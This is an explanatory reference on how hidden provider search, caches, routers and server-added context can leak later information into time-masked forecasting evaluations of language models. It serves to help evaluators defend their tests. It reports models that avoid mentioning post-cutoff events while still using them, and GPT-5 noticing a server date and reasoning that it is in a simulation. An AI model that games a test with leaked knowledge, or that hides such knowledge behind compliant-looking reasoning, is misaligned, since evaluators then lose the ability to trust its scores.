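# Hidden retrieval, caches and web search in model APIs as threats to time-masked evaluation

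## What is a time-masked test, and which sources of information must it close?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text and respond to it. Researchers have wanted to know for some years whether such models can forecast. For example, they want to know whether a model asked "Will these two countries agree a ceasefire by January?" can give a probability that is more accurate than a coin flip, and perhaps as accurate as a practised human forecaster's.

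The cleanest way to test whether a model can forecast is to ask it about events that have not happened yet, record its answers and wait. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, treat this as the ideal but explain that few people rely on it because the wait can last months or years, which is too long for anyone comparing current models. Nor can anyone repeat the test later, because by then the answers are public. Researchers therefore mostly use time-masked tests. They take events that have already been decided, pick a date before the outcome became known, and let the model use only information from before that date.

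A time-masked test depends on the model having only the information a forecaster would have had on the chosen date. If the model has access to the outcome, it is looking up the answer rather than predicting it, and the score alone does not show the difference.

For probability forecasts the usual score is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take two forecasts of 0.8:

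- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The mean is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. A model that has seen the result can answer 0.99 and receive a penalty of 0.0001.

Most evaluators use the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another, rather than running them on their own machines. The endpoint is the network address where the provider answers those requests, together with all the software behind it. Retrieval means fetching outside text, usually by a web search, and giving it to the model before it answers. In a typical time-masked test, the evaluator supplies the search tool. The model writes a query, and the evaluator's software runs it and sends the results back with the next request.

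### Three dates and a rule

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, a framework for turning expired forecasting questions into reusable tests, give the most explicit version of the rules. They work with three dates. The resolution date, τ, is the day on which the answer to a question became known. The prediction cutoff, χ, is the last date from which the model may see information for that question. The knowledge cutoff, κ, belongs to the model and not to the question: it is the date up to which the model's training data is said to run. The evaluator sets the prediction cutoff by stepping back from the resolution date by some offset δ:

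χ = τ − δ

A question then counts for a given model only if

κ ≤ χ < τ

The right-hand half keeps the answer out of the permitted period, and any positive δ is enough to ensure this. The left-hand half guards against what the model learned in training. If training ran past the prediction cutoff, the model may have absorbed later news, possibly including the result, and restricting search cannot remove it. Ma and colleagues record such a question as outside the boundary for that model and do not score it as a failure.

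One of their questions asks which book series would be finalists for Best Series at the 2026 Hugo Awards, the annual science fiction prizes. The answer came out on 16 April 2026, so with δ at one day, χ is 15 April. Kimi K2.5, for which Ma and colleagues set κ at 27 January 2026, qualifies, and so does Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, with κ at 10 March. A model trained on data through the end of April would not. Increasing δ to sixty days makes the forecast harder and moves χ back to 15 February. Kimi K2.5 still qualifies, but Doubao does not, even though its training ended five weeks before the finalists were announced, because its training data could include March news that was unavailable to a forecaster in mid-February.

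The rule is only as reliable as the dates it uses. For the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the *OracleProto* data has a resolution date of 8 June and a cutoff of 7 June, but a report naming the top three drivers appeared on 7 June, inside the permitted period. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found that report and answered perfectly in all three trials, while another, which did not search, scored zero in all three. The recorded resolution date was later than the first public disclosure, so the report was available even though the search filter worked correctly. Ma and colleagues concluded that evaluators have to check both dates.

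Some questions are unsuitable whatever dates the evaluator chooses. Ma and colleagues exclude events whose source text assumes the outcome is already known, such as an anniversary article, events decided before the cutoff but reported only afterwards, and questions whose wording gives away the result. Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which the fact that a question has already been resolved reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator reuses the question in 2025 because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

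An evaluator has the least control over κ of the three dates, because it comes from the provider. Anthropic publishes two such dates for its Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" through January 2025, but the training data runs through July 2025. An evaluator who used January in the rule would admit six months of questions whose answers may be in the training data. Paleka and colleagues give a less clear case. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of later events, until they told it that its cutoff was November 2023. It then described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since October press coverage had discussed a visit.

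They advise leaving a buffer of a few months or using the model's release date, since training cannot have included anything later. *OracleProto* is similarly cautious. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Ma and colleagues accept questions for that model only from 4 February 2026 onward.

This caution limits how many questions can be used. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions. Comparing several models on the same questions restricts the choice further, because every question must postdate the latest cutoff in the group.

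### Telling a model to forget

Several groups have tried telling a model to pretend that it is an earlier date, such as 1 January 2023, and to use no later information, but this does not work well enough. If it did, decades of settled questions would become available for testing, because evaluators would not have to discard those the model may have seen.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, compare the problem to hindsight bias, the difficulty people have in recalling what they believed before they learned an outcome. They tested models from 2024, checking first whether a model could recall a later fact and then asking again under a pretended date. In one task the model had to predict a share price a year ahead, and a forecast within 3% of the true price counted as leakage. Given only the pretended date, GPT-4o leaked in about 87% of cases. An explicit ban on later information cut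 this to 7%, but the average distance between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from about 72 to about 491, so it was not reasoning like an informed person in 2022. The same ban left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 44%. When the task was to list notable research papers from before a date, no wording brought any model's leakage below 38%.

Prompting a model to forget a fact is also easier than prompting it to forget the fact's consequences. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set the cutoff at 2018 and asked in which year the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, since nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games to 2021. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on facts asked for directly, but only about 19.2% of the time on questions like the Olympics one, where the later event shapes the answer but is never mentioned.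 Most forecasting questions are of this second kind.

Better prompts help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model had to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. On a test of 900 historical events, this raised Llama 3.3's average success from 72% to just under 90%, so about one event in ten still leaked.

A forecasting test, though, needs the model to score as it would if it really did not know the outcome. Li and colleagues measured this with nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. Telling a model to ignore everything after the cutoff closed 48% of the gap between its scores on events it had probably seen and its scores on events it could not have seen. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones, perhaps because so much of the training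 text is about elections and wars.

Li and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the later questions were just harder. First, human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Second, on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period by their dating, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. On questions that neither had seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is one pair of models, so the exact size of the difference should not carry much weight, but its direction is hard to explain without leaked knowledge.

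Reading the model's written reasoning does not solve the problem either. In the same study, models trained for reasoning avoided explicit references to later events 98.8% of the time, yet they showed a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.097 against 0.067). Gao and colleagues had found reasoning models much better at the Olympics type of question. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues counted whether a model changed its answer on command, and a model can do that while its training knowledge still shifts its probabilities. Either way, an evaluator who wants to close off training knowledge has to do it by choosing the questions.

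### The source that neither control reaches

Once a question has passed the admission rule, Ma and colleagues write the information visible to the model as the union of two sets:

I = K(≤ κ) ∪ T(≤ χ)

K is what the model learned in training, up to κ, and T is what the search tool returns, up to χ. The admission rule controls K. To control T, the evaluator's software adds the cutoff date to every search, and the model cannot alter that date. A content filter then removes any result that contains post-cutoff information.

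This is a complete list if the model gets text from nowhere else. Behind a commercial endpoint that is not guaranteed, so the formula needs a third term:

I = K(≤ κ) ∪ T(≤ χ) ∪ S

S stands for anything the provider's servers add to what the evaluator sent, such as results from a provider-side search, cached text, or standing instructions placed before the user's message. The term is this reference's addition to *OracleProto*'s formula. Ma and colleagues do list hidden caches and retrieval software among the channels that remain open, and they say that ruling these out would require evidence from the provider.

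S has no date in the formula because the evaluator doesn't know what date to give it. S may well be empty or contain nothing newer than χ, and in either case the test is sound.

Providers run searches on their own machines, often openly. Anthropic's *Server tools* documents tools, including web search, that Anthropic executes itself, and a labelled block in the response marks each use. Providers can also add much smaller amounts of information. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the standing instructions of Anthropic's Claude chat service stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, when the model's own knowledge ended in November 2024. This was the chat service, not the API, but it shows how such an addition can leak an answer. With a prediction cutoff in December 2024, the question of who would take the oath in January 2025 is easy but passes the admission rule, and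 those instructions would give the model the answer.

The two usual controls miss S, which the server adds to the prompt after the evaluator has sent the request. The admission rule compares κ, χ and τ, none of which describes what the server adds. The date limit and the content filter work on results that pass through the evaluator's own search tool, and S does not pass through it.

In the Hugo case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for the announcement of the finalists. The evaluator's search tool, whose cutoff was 15 April, returned no list of nominees, so the model relied on eligibility rules and the authors' popularity. If the endpoint had run the same query on its own servers some weeks after 16 April, with no date limit and without the evaluator's knowledge, it could easily have found the finalists. The evaluator's records would still show an admissible question, a correct cutoff and a search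 log with no list of nominees.

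## Where can an API add outside information, and does it say so?

The hidden search in the Hugo example was hypothetical. Whether something like it could happen depends on the software between the evaluator's program and the model, which engineers call middleware. There are usually several pieces of it, and different companies may run them.

### The path of one request

Suppose an evaluator asks the Hugo question in December 2026. The program sends the question, the candidate series and a line giving the date as 15 April 2026.

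An evaluator can unknowingly turn on search in their own request by copying a provider's sample code. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch providers by changing an address and a key. Tencent Cloud's *混元 OpenAI 兼容接口相关调用示例* (July 2025), a guide to calling Tencent's Hunyuan models this way, says that developers don't have to change anything else in their application. But Hunyuan also has its own settings, including `enable_enhancement`, which turns on extra functions such as search. Tencent's sample code for an ordinary chat request sets it to true.

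The request may then pass through a gateway, which is software that an organisation puts in front of its model calls, for instance to control access and spending. Alibaba Cloud sells one that can search the web. According to the company's guide to this feature, *Web search*, search is off by default, but the gateway's operator can make it run on every call, even if the request doesn't specify a search. If the operator also turns on "intent recognition", another model determines whether a search would help and rewrites the request as search queries. The gateway sends these queries to the Quark search engine and adds up to ten results to the context of the model under test.

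By default, the answer comes without a list of sources. The gateway's monitoring of model calls also leaves out the tokens used for intent recognition. The operator can limit results to the last day, week, month or year, but these windows all end in the present, so none could cut off results at 15 April. In this case the outside text would come from the evaluator's own organisation, and the company that made the model might not know about it.

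A router takes a request for a named model and chooses which company's servers will answer it, so the model's name alone does not identify the endpoint. Ma and colleagues used a router, OpenRouter, for an experiment in which four models answered the same questions under different search rules. They held the prompts, model identifiers and sampling settings constant but left OpenRouter on its default routing, so the router chose the host. They do record some of the routes in their main benchmark. For example, Kimi K2.5 ran through Alibaba's cloud, and GPT-5.4 used separate routes for its high reasoning setting and its default setting.

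Resellers can add text to the prompts they pass on. GeekAI, which sells access to many companies' models, offers web search even for models without built-in search. Its *联网搜索* ("Web search") includes a sample request for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with search switched on. GeekAI fetches the results with another company's search engine, by default a free one from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and adds them to the model's context. OpenAI's servers would presumably just receive a longer prompt.

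The company that hosts the model also determines what a search can reach. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts OpenAI models on its Bedrock service and accepts the same kind of search tool in requests as OpenAI does. OpenAI's own service searches the live web by default. AWS takes all its results from its own index and cache of the web, even when a customer permits live access, though it reserves the option to fetch live pages in later versions. Using an index does not by itself protect an evaluation, because the index can easily hold pages from after the prediction cutoff.

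Once the request reaches the provider, the provider's software can place standing instructions before the user's message and run checks that the user can't turn off. For instance, Tencent's safety review runs whether search is switched on or off.

When a model uses the evaluator's own search tool, it gets the results only after the evaluator's program sends them in a second request. A server-run tool doesn't need that second request. With Anthropic's web search, Claude decides when to search, and Anthropic's API runs the search and gives Claude the results. This can happen several times within a single request, and the model has read the pages before the evaluator receives anything.

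A sample in Zhipu AI's documentation for its GLM models shows how search results get into a prompt. The developer writes a template with a gap, which the software fills with the search results. The sample's template asks for a financial analyst's summary of the results and states that today is 11 April 2025. But the response's identifier dates the request to 27 May 2025, more than six weeks later, and the request put no limit on the age of the pages. A time-masked test has to avoid this arrangement. In another Zhipu sample, a search on 26 May for financial news from April returned an article published on 23 May.

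In the response to the first sample, Zhipu counted 4,199 prompt tokens for a one-line question, presumably because most of the prompt was search results. The model's answer also opens with a phrase that means "according to the documents you provided", although the user had provided none. This is only one sample, but it suggests that a model may not be able to distinguish the user's text from text that the server added. If so, there is little point in asking it where its information came from.

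Finally, the answer returns along the same path, and each company on the way decides how much to report about what it added. Caches can also add text at several of these points (see the next section).

### Search that the user must switch on

OpenAI, Anthropic, Tencent and Alibaba all now document ordinary model calls as calls without search. The user has to request it.

At OpenAI this holds for the Responses API, which the company recommends for new applications. Web search runs only if the request lists it as a tool and the model calls it. OpenAI returns an entry for each search and each page the model opens, and it charges for each search. The answer cites only the most relevant pages, but a developer can request the full list of sources. That list may include third-party live feeds of sports results, weather and financial data. These feeds are among the worst things a model could access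 while answering a forecasting question.

The setting `external_web_access: false` restricts OpenAI's search to stored pages, but it doesn't limit their dates, so they can still be newer than the cutoff. Older code may also use `web_search_preview`, an earlier version of the tool that OpenAI still accepts. This version ignores the setting and behaves as if live access were on.

Anthropic's API allows web search only if an administrator has enabled it for the organisation and the request includes the search tool. Google Cloud, which also hosts Claude, is stricter. For projects that belong to an organisation, a policy blocks Claude's web search by default, and any request that includes the tool fails with an error. This is the most convenient arrangement for an evaluator, because a search tool left in the request by mistake can't contaminate a forecast. Organisations that wanted to keep search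 on certain Claude versions had to permit it explicitly before 2 December 2026.

Alibaba's Qwen models work much like OpenAI's. Alibaba Cloud's *Web search* (January 2026), which covers Model Studio, the service through which customers call Qwen, tells developers to set `enable_search` to true. The model then determines whether a question needs a search. Alibaba Cloud's *联网搜索*, a more recent Chinese guide that covers Qwen4-Max, describes the same arrangement.

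Tencent's current service, TokenHub, offers Tencent's Hy models and several from DeepSeek. Tencent Cloud's *联网搜索* (November 2026) describes two search services at the same API address. Customers must activate Tencent's search in the console and also request it in each call. DeepSeek's search, which comes with the models that DeepSeek supplies directly, requires only the request. Leaving search off in the console would therefore block only Tencent's service.

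On TokenHub, the evidence of a search can also depend on the format of the request. In the Responses format, the evaluator gets the search terms the model wrote, the pages cited and the number of searches. The Chat format returns the sources and the number of searches, but a streamed answer (one sent piece by piece) has no separate search events, and Tencent notes that the client cannot see the search process. A Chat response has no source list if the model did not search or if it searched and found nothing, and only the number of searches should distinguish the two cases.

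Routers add to the number of search settings an evaluator has to check. ZenMux's *网络搜索* ("Web search") describes a router that accepts requests in four formats, each with its own way to request search: a `web_search_options` field, Anthropic's tool, OpenAI's tool, or, for the Google-compatible route, a tool called `googleSearch`. An evaluator who checks for the wrong one will conclude that search is off when it may be on.

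All of this documentation describes how the provider's software should treat the request it receives, which may differ from the one the evaluator sent. For example, if automatic search is turned on, Alibaba's gateway would add web results to a request that contained no search setting, and the model's provider would still be following its own rules.

### Search that is on unless the user switches it off

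Until 20 April 2025, all of Tencent's Hunyuan models except the smallest, hunyuan-lite, could search the web unless the request turned search off. Tencent's *对话* ("Chat") reference page, which survives in a third-party copy and dates from early 2025, judging by the models it lists, gives the defaults. Search was on, while the source list and in-text citation marks were off. A developer who set none of the three could therefore receive an answer based on web pages, with no source list or citation marks to show it.

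Tencent Cloud's official guide confirms that the search switch went from on by default to off by default at midnight on 20 April 2025, and the April 2026 version of the guide repeats the notice. Tencent does not explain the change in the guide, but says that without search the model responds faster, especially in producing its first words, while answer quality may drop in a few situations.

Tencent's old default fits the definition of hidden retrieval, in which the provider fetches outside text that the evaluator neither asked for nor can see. The table of settings listed the default, but Tencent invited developers to reuse programs written for OpenAI, and someone writing for OpenAI would have had no reason to include a switch that exists only at Tencent.

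Suppose an evaluator tests Hunyuan on 10 April 2025, with a prediction cutoff in February and a question whose answer became known in March. The evaluator reuses a program written for OpenAI, changing the address and the key. Hunyuan's server can search the web as it stands in April. Two weeks later, the evaluator repeats the test with the same program and model name, but the model now answers without web search. The score may well fall, and the evaluator could not tell why from the records. The documentation shows that such searches were possible, but not that one ran on any particular question, because Hunyuan did not search every time.

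OpenAI still offers `gpt-5-search-api` for applications built on its older Chat Completions interface. This model, whose name indicates that it searches, always retrieves information from the web before it responds. The response cites pages, but the developer cannot get the complete list of sources or restrict the search to stored pages.

GeekAI's model names are less helpful. GeekAI turns search on by default for any model with "online", "search" or "deep reasoning" in its name, and one of its examples is a deep reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3. An evaluator could easily choose that version to test longer reasoning and get web search as well.

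The table lists the defaults as the companies document them. If a guide has no date, the first column lists a model mentioned in the guide.

| Endpoint | If the request sets nothing | How to keep search off | What the response or bill reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API (names GPT-6.2 Astra) | No search | Leave out the search tool | An entry for each search; cited pages; all pages on request; a charge per search |
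| OpenAI, `gpt-5-search-api` | Always searches | Call another model | Cited pages |
| Anthropic, Claude API (names Claude Sonnet 4.5) | No search | Leave out the tool, or leave search disabled in the console | A labelled block for each use; citations |
| Tencent, Hunyuan before 20 April 2025 | Search available | Set `EnableEnhancement` to false | Sources and citation marks only on request; token totals |
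| Tencent Cloud, Hunyuan from 20 April 2025 | No search | Leave out `enable_enhancement` | Sources and citation marks only on request; token totals |
| Tencent Cloud, TokenHub, November 2026 | No search | Leave out the search setting or tool | Sources; number of searches; token totals |
| Zhipu AI, GLM (samples from May 2025) | No default stated; the sample request declares a search tool | Leave out the tool | Reference marks and token totals in the sample |
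| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen, January 2026 | No search | Leave out `enable_search` | Sources on request in Alibaba's own DashScope format |
| Alibaba Cloud, AI Gateway (names Qwen-Max) | No search, unless the operator has set it to run on every call | Operator turns the feature off | Sources only if the operator chooses; tokens for intent recognition missing from call monitoring |
| GeekAI, models named "online", "search" or "deep reasoning" | Searches by default | Call another model | Extra tokens or a charge per search |

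These defaults can't be assumed to apply at other companies, so before using Perplexity's Sonar, xAI's own API, Gemini, Groq's Compound, OpenRouter's web options or Baidu's ERNIE, an evaluator has to look up the default for each and note the date. The date matters because defaults can change, as Hunyuan's did. A guide from July 2025 gives the correct Hunyuan default for July but not for March. Zhipu's guide shows an `enable` field without giving its default, so the cautious choice would be to set the field to false explicitly and check that search stays off.

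### The date that GPT-5 already had

At least one API has supplied context its users had not sent. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, reported in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* that GPT-5 had access to the real date when called through the API. In one test, the instructions gave the date as 10 August 2026. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 mini noted a conflict with "my system date of September 17, 2025" and considered asking the user whether to simulate the later date.

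A model cannot learn from its training data the date on which it will be used, so the date must have come with the request or been added on the server. The test had supplied a different date, so the server must have added the current one. A respondent who appears to work at OpenAI did not dispute this. He offered to look into a setting that would let developers override the date, and later wrote that the API team was mostly in favour but that it would not happen soon. According to Andon Labs, no other provider added the date in this way at the time.

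Andon Labs had chosen a future date so that it could give the same test to later models. When someone suggested inserting the current date instead, it replied that the results would no longer be reproducible. It worried most that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. The traces gave some support for this, as one shows the model reasoning about a daily fee that "the simulation will automatically deduct".

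The damage to a forecasting test is smaller but real. In the terms of the previous section, S contained a date but no outcome. A model that receives the Hugo question with a stated date of 15 April, but also sees a server date in December, can still infer that the finalists are already public. The same clue gave away the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. A model that notices the conflict may also stop taking the stated cutoff seriously.

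One commenter under the post asked whether GPT-5 was still a "model" or had become "black box software" that might run web searches, add hidden context or filter text behind the scenes. The commenter correctly pointed out that if GPT-5 did search, overriding the date would not help, because the results would still come from today's internet. But the commenter offered no evidence that it had searched, and the traces document only a date. Andon Labs replied only that it needed to understand better what providers do behind their APIs.

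### Has anyone documented undisclosed retrieval?

None of the documentation or cases described here shows a plain model endpoint fetching outside text when the user had not asked for search and the provider had not documented the retrieval. The hidden searches in the GPT-5 discussion are speculation.

That offers limited reassurance, because outsiders would struggle to document a search that leaves no trace in the response. The real date that the server added for GPT-5 came to light because a test deliberately supplied a false one. If the test had supplied the correct date, probably nobody would have noticed the addition.

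Providers have commercial reasons to avoid undisclosed searches. OpenAI and Tencent charge for each search, so a provider that searched in secret would be giving away something it could sell. Searching also slows the answer, which developers notice. But search improves some answers, and a provider competing on quality may accept the delay, as Tencent evidently did until April 2025. Tencent's old search default is the closest documented case to a secret search, though Tencent had described it in its table of settings.

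## Which caches can carry later information?

A cache stores earlier work so that software doesn't have to repeat it. Whether a cache threatens a time-masked test depends mainly on whether it holds text or calculations. Stored text can give the model information that isn't in the prompt, while stored calculations on the prompt can't.

Cached text is usually recent enough to contain information from after the cutoff. If a cache deletes its entries after a lifetime L, anything it returns at time t dates from t − L or later. Suppose an evaluator asks the Hugo question on 1 December 2026 with a cutoff of 15 April, 230 days earlier. Among the gateways and routers described below, the longest documented lifetime for a stored answer is one month, so any stored answer they return dates from well after the cutoff and could contain later news.

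### Stored calculations

Before a model answers, it processes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. This produces what OpenAI calls key-value states, which the model refers back to as it writes. A prefix cache keeps these states for the opening part of a prompt and reuses them when another request opens with the same text. In Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, that opening part covers the tool definitions, standing instructions and messages, in that order. If an evaluator sends 500 questions under the same long instructions, the provider can therefore avoid processing those instructions each time.

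Reusing cached states adds no facts to a prompt. In the type of model behind virtually all chat services, the states for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the states for "The quick brown fox" are the same whether the next word is "jumps" or "runs". Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* that reusing these states preserves the model's behaviour exactly. A hidden search could leak news by putting it at the top of the prompt. The provider might then cache the states for that news too, but another request could reuse them only if it contained the same news.

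Reusing cached states can sometimes change a model's output. Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, gave numbers that differed by about 0.0001 or less on a cache hit. They suspect that the cache stores its states at lower precision. Some experimental methods also reuse states when the openings of two prompts don't match exactly, which can change the model's behaviour, but the providers that had announced prompt caching by the time of the study all required an exact match.

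### What response times reveal

Response times can reveal a prefix cache, because the first token of the answer arrives sooner on a cache hit. Gu and colleagues used this difference to audit 17 API providers in September and early October 2024. They built prompts of 5,000 random letters so that no prompt would match an earlier one by accident. They produced a miss by sending a new random prompt, and a hit by sending one prompt up to 25 times and then another that shared its first 95%. They limited the answer to one token, so that the total response time equaled the time to the first token, and collected 250 timings each for hits and misses.

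If nothing is cached, the two sets of timings should follow the same distribution. Gu and colleagues tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and counted a result only if its probability of arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸. They then repeated the test with the two prompts sent by different users and by different organisations.

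Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these, one customer's prompt could speed up the response to a stranger's, though at OpenAI this applied only to the embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache within an organisation but not beyond it, as both companies' documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after the researchers notified them, so the results describe 2024 rather than the present.

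A hit of this sort is harmless to a forecasting test, because it means that somebody sharing the cache recently sent a prompt with the same opening, and the model still writes a new answer. A normal response time is also weak evidence that there was no hit. DeepSeek reported cache hits in its responses, yet the audit found no difference in its timings. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in response time between hits and misses on their own servers. They found that it grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and disappeared under heavy load.

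### Stored answers

A response cache stores the finished answer and returns it without running the model. The simplest version requires an identical request. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes one that is off by default and matches on the customer's API key, the model, the request format and a fingerprint of the full request body. It keeps answers for five minutes unless the customer sets a different lifetime of up to 24 hours. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a similar gateway cache, also off by default, that can keep answers for up to one month.

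An exact-match cache treats a question asked "as of 15 April" and the same question asked as of today as different requests, because the stated cutoff is part of the request. But it can still repeat a leak. Suppose a provider's servers search the web on Monday without being asked, and the model names the Hugo finalists. On Tuesday the provider turns the search off. A response cache that keeps entries for a week would still return Monday's answer, and a check of the provider's current settings would show nothing wrong.

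Cloudflare also lets customers replace the fingerprint with their own key, and all requests with the same key then share one answer. An evaluator who used the question's number as the key and asked each question at several cutoffs would get the first answer back at every cutoff.

### Matching by meaning

People rarely phrase a question the same way twice, so exact matching misses many repeats. A semantic cache accepts similar requests as well. Bang (2023), in *GPTCache*, described an early open-source version. The software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new request's embedding **q** with each stored embedding **e** by cosine similarity:

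sim(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. If the best match reaches a set threshold, the user gets the stored answer.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the problem. Suppose a colleague uses a search-enabled model in December to ask which series were finalists for the 2026 Hugo, and the answer lists them. A minute later, the forecasting test sends the same question through the same gateway, adding that today is 15 April 2026. Let the first two numbers represent the subject and the third the date:

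- stored question: e = (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), with length 1.00
- test question: q = (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), with length 0.99

sim = (0.64 + 0.30 + 0.00) / (0.99 × 1.00) ≈ 0.95

With a threshold of 0.9, this is a match, and the evaluator receives the list of finalists. The date, on which the whole test depends, lowers the similarity by only 0.05 because most of the wording is about the Hugo Awards. The model under test has seen neither the question nor any later information, but the evaluator will credit it with a perfect forecast.

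The threshold in this example is realistic. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (Bhattacharya and Gazi, 2026) describes an answer engine, OreoLook, that uses a default threshold of 0.90, and reports a similarity of about 0.94 between "weather India" and "India weather forecast". OreoLook limits the risk by keeping answers for only five minutes and never sharing them between sessions.

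Similarity matching also often fails to distinguish questions when a small difference changes the answer. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) collected 20 pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers, such as the price of an iPhone 16 and of an iPhone 16 Pro. Similarity alone would have accepted all 20 pairs as matches, though at a much looser threshold of 0.40. An extra check on the names in each question blocked 15 of them.

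Some gateways don't compare the cutoff at all. Evaluators often put it in the system message, which holds the standing instructions. Microsoft's Azure gateway has a setting that removes system messages before the comparison. The setting is off by default, but Microsoft recommends turning it on and does so in its sample configuration. Two requests that differ only in a system-message cutoff would then look identical. Google Cloud's *SemanticCacheLookup policy* has a similar effect by default, since it compares only the last piece of text in the last message. Zuplo's *AI Gateway Semantic Cache* is safer because it reuses an answer to a similar question only if the system context matches exactly. This protects a cutoff in the system message but not one in the question itself.

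The thresholds are also easy to misread, because a higher number is stricter at Google and a lower number is stricter at Microsoft. Google's default is 0.9. Microsoft suggests starting at 0.05 and warns of mismatches above 0.2. If an operator copied Google's 0.9 into Microsoft's gateway, the gateway would match questions that have little in common.

Both companies warn that a semantic cache can return outdated or incorrect answers. In a time-masked test, the problem is an answer that is too recent, and the usual safeguards don't address it. Mansoor and colleagues' system, FreshCache, estimates the probability that a stored answer has gone out of date and rejects it if the risk is too high. It would accept an answer from five minutes ago for a question that is supposed to come from April.

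Stored answers often last only a short time (60 seconds by default in Google Cloud's *Get started with semantic caching policies*), and an operator has to set up the cache, so a stranger is unlikely to be the source of a cached answer containing later information. The evaluator's own experiment is a more likely source, because evaluators often run the same questions with and without search, or at several cutoffs, and may send all the runs through one gateway within minutes.

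### Stored pages and search results

Search software also caches what it finds. FreshCache stores finished answers, lists of web addresses and page text, and sets a separate limit on acceptable risk for each. A copy saved before the cutoff can't contain later news, but a cache built for today's users, like the search indexes described earlier, can easily hold newer pages.

A list of web addresses can reveal an outcome before the model opens any page, since many news sites put the headline in the address. FreshCache reuses a list if the new query resembles the old one and the list is unlikely to have changed. Its published rule doesn't check whether the two searches had the same date limit. If an evaluator's search tool sent the date limit separately from the query text, a cache built this way could answer a search limited to April with addresses from a search that had no date limit.

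Stored summaries are harder to filter than stored pages because a page usually has a publication date, whereas a summary that combines five pages may have none. Without a date, the content filter would have to detect later information from the summary's wording.

OreoLook's third cache holds only embeddings calculated from web pages, which it shares between all users for 24 hours. The embeddings might affect which pages the software selects, but they contain no text for the model to read.

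### Stored conversations

A model doesn't remember earlier requests. To continue a conversation, a program has to send the earlier messages again, and that program may run on the provider's servers. OreoLook keeps the 20 most recent messages of each session in fast memory and moves older ones to disk. If a user returns hours or days later, it reloads the last 20 automatically. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, Azure's OpenAI service keeps response data for 30 days by default. Storage alone is harmless here, because the old text affects a new answer only if the new request continues from it.

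Stored conversations can carry later information into a test even when every search respects its cutoff date. Suppose an evaluator asks a list of questions in one session. The first question has a June cutoff, so the search tool correctly returns news from May. The second has an April cutoff, but the May news is still in the conversation when the model answers it. The evaluator should have started a new session for the second question.

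Memory features save notes about a user or a task and insert them into later prompts, so information can carry over from one conversation to others. Bhattacharya and Gazi contrast their fixed rule with MemGPT, where the model controls what moves in and out of storage. With that design, the evaluator can't tell from the settings alone which earlier material an answer drew on.

### Traces on the public web

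Earlier test runs can also leave material where any search engine can find it. Anthropic described this in a 2026 report on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for every search, even if no product matches. When an AI agent searched such a site, the site published the agent's search terms on a public page that later agents working on the same question could find.

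Those pages held earlier agents' guesses rather than confirmed answers. Such pages could do more damage in a forecasting test, because an agent with unrestricted search might learn the outcome and include it in its next query. This can happen without anyone running a cache, and a new API key or session won't remove the page. Published transcripts and answer lists can have the same effect.

### When every trial is the same trial

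Caches can distort a test even if no later information gets through. Models answer with some randomness, so evaluators often ask each question several times and average the forecasts, which assumes that the trials are independent. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows how a simple response cache breaks this assumption. In its example, a model asked twice to choose a number between 1 and 1,000 gave 92 and then 747. With a cache, the model gave 131 the first time, and the cache returned 131 the second time.

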